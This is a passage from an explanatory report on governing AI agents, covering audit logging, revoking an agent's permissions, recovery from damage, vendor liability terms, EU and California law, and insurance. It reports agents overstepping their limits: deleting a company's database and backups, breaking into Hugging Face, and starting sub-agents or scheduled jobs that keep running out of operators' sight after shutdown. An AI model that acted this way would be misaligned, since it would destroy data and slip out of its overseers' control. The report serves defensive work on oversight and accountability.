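The six agencies' guidance treats the difficulty of tracing errors as an accountability risk. In its example, planning, retrieval and execution agents work together to approve payments or update records. When an error occurs, the company struggles to find which component or design choice caused it, because each agent made part of the decision and the logs are fragmented. Agents may also start sub-agents that operators can't see, or use tools outside the monitored system. The same prompt can lead to different actions each time, so an investigator who reruns the task once may not reproduce the error.

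Logging everything isn't enough, because the agencies warn that agents' logs can be huge, repetitive and loosely structured. What an investigator needs most is a way to connect the entries. For the earlier job of deleting old login records, a useful record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Request | Task 4417, from the engineer's account at 14:02: "Delete login records over 90 days old" |
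| Agents | Planning agent 12 passed the task to database agent 31 |
| Permission | Token for the sessions table only, valid until 15:00, under version 8 of the access rules |
| Approval | A second engineer approved the exact command at 14:06 |
| Action | The full deletion command, including the date condition |
| Result | 48,210 records deleted at 14:07 |

*SARC* (2026) asks who requested an action, which agents planned and executed it, which tool they used, and under whose authority and within what constraints they acted. Every system involved has to record the same task number. Otherwise, an investigator trying to answer these questions has to match log entries by time, which is unreliable when dozens of agents run at once.

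The record should also come from more than one source. *Five Primitives* objects that in conventional logging, the party whose behaviour is in question writes, stores and displays the evidence. The agencies recommend checking agents' reports against system logs, using several independent monitoring systems. If the agent reports 48,210 deletions but the database log shows 90,000, the company can investigate the discrepancy.

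Surapani and colleagues add that all the logs must still exist and be searchable when the investigation begins. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false police tip, so a company that deletes its logs after 30 days could lose the evidence of a similar incident.

### Why an agent's work can outlast its session

Suppose an agent that manages customer accounts has started two sub-agents and scheduled a nightly job to delete inactive accounts. An employee notices that it is choosing the wrong accounts and closes the session. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why each of the obvious ways to stop the agent may leave some of its work running:

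- Ending the agent's program stops only that program. The nightly job belongs to a scheduler, which will start it at the usual time.
- A cancellation request may arrive too late. Under MCP and A2A, a standard for communication between agents, the system that receives the request tries to stop the work but doesn't guarantee it.
- Revoking a token stops new requests that use it. Other tokens that the agent obtained with it may still work, and a service may finish a job it has already accepted.

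Sub-agents may keep running, out of sight, after a company terminates the agent that supervised them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this problem and recommends passing the stop signal down to every sub-agent. The Vercel breach involved a similar problem, since the stolen token still worked after Context.ai had shut down its servers.

Zhu and Wang describe what it would take to revoke an agent's permission completely. The company first stops issuing new permissions based on the one being revoked. Each system that could act for the agent then refuses requests that depend on that permission. Finally, the company accounts for everything already under way, including sub-agents, tokens, scheduled jobs, reservations and messages between systems. If any system can't report its state, the company has to treat the outcome of the revocation as unknown, even if nothing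 has happened for an hour.

The procedure does not stop work authorised by someone else. If two departments share an agent, one can withdraw its permission without stopping the other's tasks, provided the agent actually switches to the other department's permission.

Zhu and Wang tested the method on 17 small scenarios. Actions the agent had already scheduled still went ahead when they only cancelled the task or withdrew the original permission, but not when the receiving system also refused such actions. The tests didn't involve real providers, and the method can't confirm a complete stop if an outside service offers no way to check.

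Few companies could do all of this today, but short-lived tokens let them do some of it. If nobody can renew a token without a fresh check, a forgotten sub-agent loses its access when the token expires. The nightly job should also have to request a new token each time it runs, so the company can stop it by refusing the request.

A company that no longer needs an agent has to deprovision it, which means permanently removing its identity and permissions from every system. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes this from revoking a session. Someone also has to take over or shut down whatever the agent owns, or the company will leave working access that nobody monitors.

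Stopping an agent can cause damage, for example if it is halfway through moving records from one database to another. The company then has to finish the job by hand or put the records back.

### What a company can undo

A backup helps only if the agent can't delete it too, and PocketOS's backups seemed to have vanished along with its database. It is safer to keep copies in a separate account where none of the agent's credentials work, and to let the backup program add new copies but not delete old ones. The company also won't know whether a backup works until someone has restored one.

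Delayed deletion, which Railway added to its API after the PocketOS case, makes recovery quick, but only if somebody notices before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a table at six on Friday evening and the delay is 48 hours, the data is permanently erased at six on Sunday evening. Staff who return at nine on Monday morning are 15 hours too late, so a company that closes at weekends needs a longer delay or an alert that reaches someone at home.

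Releasing changes in stages limits how many people a mistake affects. A company might release an agent's new code to 1% of its customers and watch for errors before releasing it to the rest. If the code breaks the payment page, the company can switch back to the old version before the other 99% are affected.

Small errors made over a long period are harder to reverse than one large deletion. If an agent enters the wrong tax code on some invoices for three weeks, the latest backup will contain the same errors, and restoring a backup from before the errors would erase three weeks of everyone else's work. If the log records each value before and after the agent changed it, the company can reverse the agent's changes without undoing anyone else's work. It will still have to contact the customers who paid the wrong amount.

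None of these methods can undo a disclosure. The company can replace a password that an agent has sent out, but it can only ask the recipient to delete source code or a list of planned redundancies. When deciding which actions need approval, a company should therefore treat sending confidential material outside as irreversible, even though it changes nothing in the company's own systems.

### How ready companies say they are

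Security vendors pay for many of the surveys on this subject. One exception is the 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and governance, although ISACA sells training and certification in these fields. ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026) covers the worldwide sample, and Compare the Cloud reports the European one.

The vendor survey in the table below is from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. Stojan's *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (2026) reports the survey's results. The monitoring figure comes from the study by Salerno and colleagues, most of whom work at universities in Sweden, Australia and the Netherlands.

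| Subject | Result | Respondents | Who ran the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping | 56% don't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident | More than 3,400 worldwide | Professional association |
| Stopping | 21% could halt one within half an hour | 681 in Europe | Professional association |
| Ownership | 20% can't say who would be accountable if an AI system caused harm | 681 in Europe | Professional association |
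| Tracing | 42% are confident they could investigate and explain a serious AI failure | 681 in Europe | Professional association |
| Tracing | 26% are very confident they could prove that an agent caused an incident | 300 business leaders | Security vendor |
| Monitoring | 40% let agents run with little active monitoring | 107 software practitioners | University researchers |

ISACA asked about AI systems in general, so some respondents may have had a chatbot in mind. Respondents who didn't know how quickly their company could halt a system may have colleagues who do. The European results come from the same poll as the worldwide results, so they aren't independent confirmation. Salerno and colleagues relied on volunteers, who may have stronger views about agents than most practitioners.

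Vendors tend to describe the problem in stronger terms. Stojan quotes Jai Dargan, chief executive of the identity-security company Hydden, as saying that most enterprises can't tell who created an agent or who authorised its access. In ISACA's European sample, only a fifth couldn't name who would be accountable for harm. Dargan may still be right, because a company can have a manager responsible for AI without knowing who set up a particular agent.

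Perhaps the most worrying figure is that only 12% of the poll's respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, according to ISACA. A company can run such a test in an afternoon. In a staging environment, one employee has an agent start a sub-agent, schedule a harmless job for that night and change 100 marked records. A separate team, told only that something is wrong, then has to find out who made the request, stop everything the agent started and restore the records. The company times each part and checks the next morning whether the scheduled job ran.

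## Who pays when an agent causes damage

Suppose a wholesaler rents a billing agent from a vendor, and the agent deletes two years of customer accounts. The wholesaler can't send invoices, and some of its customers don't get their deliveries. The loss falls first on the wholesaler, because it owned the data and promised the deliveries. It will bear the whole loss unless its contract with the vendor, the law or an insurance policy shifts some of the loss to someone else.

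### Terms that limit what a vendor owes

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business use of its models, include most of the usual limits on liability. Anthropic supplies the service "as is", meaning with any faults it has. It also disclaims implied warranties, which are promises the law would otherwise add to a sale, such as that a product is fit for its purpose. If an agent misunderstands a task and deletes the wrong accounts, the customer may struggle to identify a promise that Anthropic broke.

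If a customer has a valid claim, Anthropic's terms still cap liability at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also exclude some kinds of loss altogether, including lost profits, revenue, business and data. Both limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent and could have foreseen the loss. They also apply to Anthropic's claims against the customer, which is not true of every vendor's terms.

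Contracts deal separately with claims by outsiders, usually through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other party's costs when someone else makes a claim. Anthropic indemnifies paying customers against claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property, and the cap on its liability doesn't apply to this indemnity. It offers no similar indemnity for a claim that an agent sent a supplier's money to the wrong account.

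Some vendors have added terms specifically about agents. Docker (2026), whose software runs programs in isolated environments, updated its subscription agreement in August to make the customer solely responsible for what an agent does, "regardless of whether the action was anticipated, authorized in advance, or foreseeable". The customer must also defend Docker against outsiders' claims about the agent's actions and pay any damages and legal costs. The agreement caps Docker's liability at 12 months' fees but does not cap the customer's.

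Docker sells sandboxes for confining agents, but its agreement excludes losses from "failure of security mechanisms". A company that paid for a sandbox could have trouble recovering any money from Docker if the sandbox failed and the agent deleted files outside it. The exclusion applies even when the failure is Docker's fault, though many failures would be the customer's fault because the customer decides which files and network addresses the sandbox allows.

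Cloudways, a hosting company, accepts no liability for an "unauthorized action taken by your agent" that arises from the ready-made skills and templates it supplies. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* collects similar clauses from other companies. PromptArmor sells alerts about changes in such terms, so it has a reason to make them sound alarming, but its examples vary considerably. Splunk, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, appears to remain liable for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence. Its customers are responsible if they misconfigure an agent or skip the required human review.

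The word "agent" can mislead customers. In law, an agent such as a lawyer or an estate agent owes duties of loyalty and care to the person they act for. According to Loyal Agents, a project that wants AI providers to accept such duties, OpenAI and xAI expressly deny in their business terms that they are the customer's agents.

### How common these terms are

Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined the published terms of 86 products. The two law professors drew the products from a venture capital firm's list of the 50 most visited generative AI sites and a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to follow. Their assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025, and at least two people reviewed each set.

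| What the terms do | Products | Share of 86 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclude or limit warranties | 84 | 97.7% |
| Exclude whole categories of loss | 83 | 96.5% |
| Allow changes without the other party's agreement | 83 | 96.5% |
| Require the user to indemnify the provider | 75 | 87.2% |
| Rule out negligence claims | 73 | 84.9% |
| Cap or fix the damages | 72 | 83.7% |
| Indemnify the user if output infringes copyright | 2 | 2.3% |

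Of the 72 products that capped or fixed damages, 24 limited them to what the user had paid, which is nothing for a free product. Another 41 combined that amount with a fixed sum, and seven used only a fixed sum of between $50 and $500.

A few findings were better for users. About half of the terms required arbitration, in which a private tribunal decides a dispute, compared with about two-thirds in an earlier study of online terms in other industries. Most that required it still let users take certain disputes to court, usually small claims court. Of the 36 terms that dealt with the cost of resolving a dispute, only one expressly required the user to pay it.

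The study tells us more about the terms a small firm accepts by clicking "agree" than about those a bank can negotiate. Newman and Sawicki left out four enterprise products, including IBM Watson, because their makers rely heavily on private documents. They also left out the large cloud companies' AI services. Some of the terms they counted may be unenforceable, but a customer who believes a term is binding may never challenge it in court.

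In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack reports a comparison of AI vendors with the rest of the software market by TermScout, a company that rates contracts. It found that 92% of AI vendors claimed rights to use customers' data beyond what the service needed, compared with a market average of 63%. Only 17% promised that the product would work as its documentation described, compared with 42% for rented software in general. The shares that capped their liability were much closer, at 88% and 81%. So caps are normal for software, and AI contracts stand out more for their claims on data and their weak promises about performance.

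Mack's guide is undated and doesn't give the number of AI contracts. Its figures probably date from around 31 March 2025, when Mack made similar points in *Strategies for Negotiating AI Vendor Contracts* (Mack, 2025). They may not describe a particular vendor today. For example, Anthropic's business terms bar it from training models on customers' content.

*Agentic AI* (2026), a February briefing from the law firm Clifford Chance, warns that customers often bear the loss even when they have configured an agent correctly. It says most technology contracts exclude the losses that a faulty agent is most likely to cause, such as lost profits from a mispriced product or a database deleted by a coding agent. The firm earns fees by negotiating such contracts, but the published terms of Anthropic and Docker fit its description.

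### A $2 million loss on a $60,000 contract

Suppose the wholesaler pays its vendor $60,000 a year, and the deletion costs the wholesaler $2 million: $1.6 million in lost business, $370,000 to rebuild the data, and $30,000 for outside specialists in the first few days. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees, the wholesaler can recover at most $60,000, or 3% of its loss.

If the contract also excludes lost business and lost data, only the specialists' $30,000 is still recoverable, and the cap no longer matters. The table shows the most the wholesaler could recover under different terms, assuming it can prove a valid claim and that "lost data" includes the cost of rebuilding the data.

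| Terms | Most it can recover | Share of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap of 12 months' fees | $60,000 | 3% |
| The same cap, with lost business and data excluded | $30,000 | 1.5% |
| Cap of five years' fees, with the same exclusions | $30,000 | 1.5% |
| Cap of 12 months' fees, plus a separate $1 million cap for lost data, with only lost business excluded | $400,000 | 20% |

A customer that negotiates a higher cap but leaves the exclusions unchanged may therefore gain nothing. In this example, coverage for lost data is worth far more to the customer than a cap five times as high.

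The cap can be lower for new customers, because Anthropic and Docker both base it on what the customer has paid in the previous 12 months. If the wholesaler paid monthly and the agent deleted the accounts after two payments of $5,000, the cap would be $10,000, or 0.5% of the loss.

### The vendors' case

Vendors argue that the customer decides what an agent can do. The wholesaler chose to let the agent delete accounts and could have kept a backup that the agent couldn't reach. Docker's agreement reflects this argument by treating each action as one that the customer enabled, configured and initiated. If vendors paid for every loss, customers would also have less reason to be careful.

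The other argument is that open-ended liability is hard to reconcile with the fees vendors charge, especially when damage surfaces long after delivery. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a September 2026 post by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports this as vendors' view. Suppose a vendor charges each customer $60,000 a year. If one customer in 100 suffers a $2 million loss each year, full compensation would cost the vendor an average of $20,000 per customer. If one in 10,000 does, the average is only $200. Without reliable data on failure rates, a vendor can't be confident how much to charge to cover such losses.

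Many customers may also suffer losses at the same time. If a faulty update made the same agent delete data at 200 of these customers on one day, the vendor would owe $400 million, more than six years of its revenue.

The argument about permissions is convincing when the customer granted far more access than the job needed, but weaker when an agent misuses a permission it needed. The wholesaler can't retrain the model and probably can't inspect it. Clifford Chance calls it a contradiction that the supplier largely controls how the agent behaves while the customer takes the consequences if that behaviour breaks the law.

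The price argument justifies some limit on liability, but not a limit of one year's fees. A vendor is better placed than any single customer to estimate the risk and charge for it, because it can see how its agent performs for all of its customers. A customer could then choose between a cheap contract with a low cap and a more expensive one with real cover for lost data.

### Splitting the risk

Morgan Lewis proposes that each party should bear the risks it controls. A vendor that uses AI to write software would remain liable for security flaws in the code it tested and delivered. The customer would bear the loss if it changed the code without retesting it, or skipped a review it had agreed to do. The general liability cap would still apply to ordinary defects, and the contract could set separate or higher caps for particular risks, such as breaches of confidentiality.

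The post is about finished work, such as a report or a piece of code, that the customer can check when the vendor delivers it. The customer can't check an agent's actions in a production system beforehand unless each one waits for approval. The principle can still apply if the contract makes the customer responsible for the agent's permissions and the vendor responsible for the agent's choices within them. The wholesaler would then pay if it had given the agent administrator rights the agent didn't need, and the vendor would pay if the wholesaler had asked the agent to close ten accounts and the agent deleted ten thousand.

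Splitting liability this way depends on evidence of what the agent did, and the vendor may hold most of it. According to Clifford Chance, many older contracts give the customer no right to see the agent's logs or to get the vendor's help with an investigation. A vendor that refuses a higher liability cap may still agree to provide logs, which would cost it less.

Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) suggests another approach, in which the vendor uses the agent to provide a service instead of renting it out. The wholesaler would buy completed billing, as it might from an outsourcing firm, and the vendor would be responsible for the quality of the work. The contract would set measurable targets for accuracy and speed, with remedies if the vendor missed them. If a vendor won't take on that role, Faegre Drinker recommends adding similar targets to an ordinary software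 contract, along with a right to audit and monitor what the agent does.

Accuracy targets in a vendor contract work well for frequent small errors but may do nothing about a rare large one. If an agent pays 10,000 invoices a month and the vendor promises 99.5% accuracy, the contract allows 50 mistakes a month, and sending $2 million to the wrong account counts as one of them. The customer would need a separate promise about large payments, or a rule that a person must approve them.

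These arrangements are also less useful when the vendor depends on another company's model. A small vendor might accept a $1 million cap on its liability for lost data, but if the model caused the loss, the vendor's contract with the model's developer may limit what it can recover to a year of fees. The vendor would have to pay the rest itself, so a customer should ask whether it has the money or insurance to do so.

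### What California law bars as a defence

A liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it. If the wholesaler's agent publishes a customer's bank details, that customer can sue the wholesaler, and perhaps the vendor, under the general law.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* reports that some developers had tried to use this defence. Because the law covers those who used the AI, it applies to deploying companies as well as vendors.

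The law doesn't make anyone liable automatically. The person suing still has to prove their case, for example by showing that the wholesaler was careless in giving the agent access to bank details. The defendant can present other defences, including evidence about what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it, or argue that somebody else was partly at fault.

A company may not argue that its agent acted on its own, but it may argue that no reasonable company would have expected what the agent did. These are nearly the same argument when an agent behaves unpredictably, so the two could be hard to separate. The second argument should get harder to make as incidents accumulate, because a company that deploys an agent after the PocketOS deletion can't easily call a deleted database unforeseeable.

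AB 316 doesn't change how a vendor and its customer divide the cost. Suppose a court awards an outsider $500,000 and finds the vendor 40% at fault. The vendor's share is $200,000, but under an indemnity like Docker's it could ask the customer to reimburse that amount and its legal costs. A court might read the clause more narrowly if the vendor had been negligent.

### Whom the EU directive protects

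The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage their defective products cause, even if they weren't careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. Software now counts as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024). A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

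A business that loses its own data can't claim compensation under the directive, for two reasons. Only natural persons, meaning human beings, have a right to compensation. The directive also covers the destruction or corruption of data only if the data are "not used for professional purposes", according to the European Parliament's summary. A self-employed photographer whose agent deletes client files is a natural person but can't claim for them, because the files are used for work. If the agent deleted the photographer's family pictures, the directive could apply.

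The directive also excludes other common losses from agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it covers harm to people but not lost money. If a consumer's agent pays the wrong person, the consumer can't recover the payment under the directive. JPMorgan's terms of use, which PromptArmor quotes, hold the customer responsible for such losses, even when the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it".

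The directive matters to a deploying company mainly because the company could be sued under it. ActuIA explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable as the manufacturer would be. Suppose a clinic chain puts its name on a vendor's agent and sells it to patients as a health assistant. If the agent's bad advice injures a patient, the patient could claim against the chain without proving that the chain was careless. The chain can't exclude such a claim in its terms and conditions, because the directive forbids contracts that limit an injured person's rights under it.

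Businesses might have gained more from a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims, including companies, to prove that someone was at fault, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, which also reports that recent incidents involving agents have intensified the debate. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still divided in late October over whether to bring such rules back.

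### A lawsuit and a draft law in the United States

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. As of early December, the allegations had not been tested in court.

The suit could show what a court expects of a company that runs very capable agents. AB 316 still lets defendants dispute foreseeability, so a ruling on that point could guide later cases about ordinary deployments. No contract with OpenAI limits what California can claim over harm to the public. But a win for the state wouldn't necessarily compensate companies that suffered losses.

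The SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. The bill would clearly help an outsider whose systems an agent had damaged. Depending on the final wording, a company that deploys an agent might not count as a third party, because it is a customer of the developer or of one of the developer's customers.

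### Insurance

A company can also buy insurance to cover some of the risk. General liability policies cover claims by outsiders, mostly for injury and damage to physical property, which under standard US wording doesn't include electronic data. A cyber policy is more likely to cover the cost of restoring data. But some pay only after a security failure, and the deletion of a database by an agent using a valid credential may not qualify.

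Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, prepared optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, available from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time. An optional exclusion applies only if an insurer adds it to a policy, so these filings don't show how many businesses have lost cover.

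Insurers, like vendors, struggle to set a price. They have only a few years of claims to learn from. They also can't spread the risk as they do with fires, which rarely damage many insured buildings at once, because one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of policyholders at the same time.

A company that deploys agents should describe a specific event to its insurer and ask for a written answer on whether its policy covers it. The wholesaler could ask whether its policy would pay if an agent using a valid credential deleted its customer accounts, with no intruder involved. It should ask separately about lost business and about claims from its own customers, since different policies may cover them.

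### Who is responsible and who actually pays

The legally responsible party may never pay, because a claimant also needs evidence, a claim large enough to justify the cost of a dispute, and a defendant that can afford to pay. Anthropic's terms, for example, require most disputes with business customers to go to arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin. On a $30,000 claim, the wholesaler's legal fees could exceed the amount it recovered.

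| Who suffers the loss | Who may be responsible in law | Who is likely to pay in practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The deploying company, which loses its own data | The vendor, if it broke a promise or was negligent | The deploying company, apart from a small sum from the vendor and whatever its insurer covers |
| A business customer of the deploying company | The deploying company, and perhaps the vendor | The deploying company or its insurer, possibly including the vendor's share under an indemnity |
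| A consumer in the EU whom a defective agent injures | The manufacturer, or the company that put its brand on the agent | The same company, if it has the money |
| A stranger who suffers a small loss | Whoever was careless | Often the stranger, because the claim costs too much to pursue |

An example of the last case is the customer whom an agent removed from a gym's waiting list. Even if somebody was at fault, a missed class is too small a loss to justify hiring a lawyer.

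A company deploying an agent should consider the first row when deciding how much access to grant. In the earlier comparison between the value of a permission and the harm it risks, H was the loss left after repairs. Subtracting what the wholesaler expects the vendor to pay would reduce H from $2 million to $1.97 million at best, which would hardly change the decision. A backup that the agent couldn't delete would reduce H far more.
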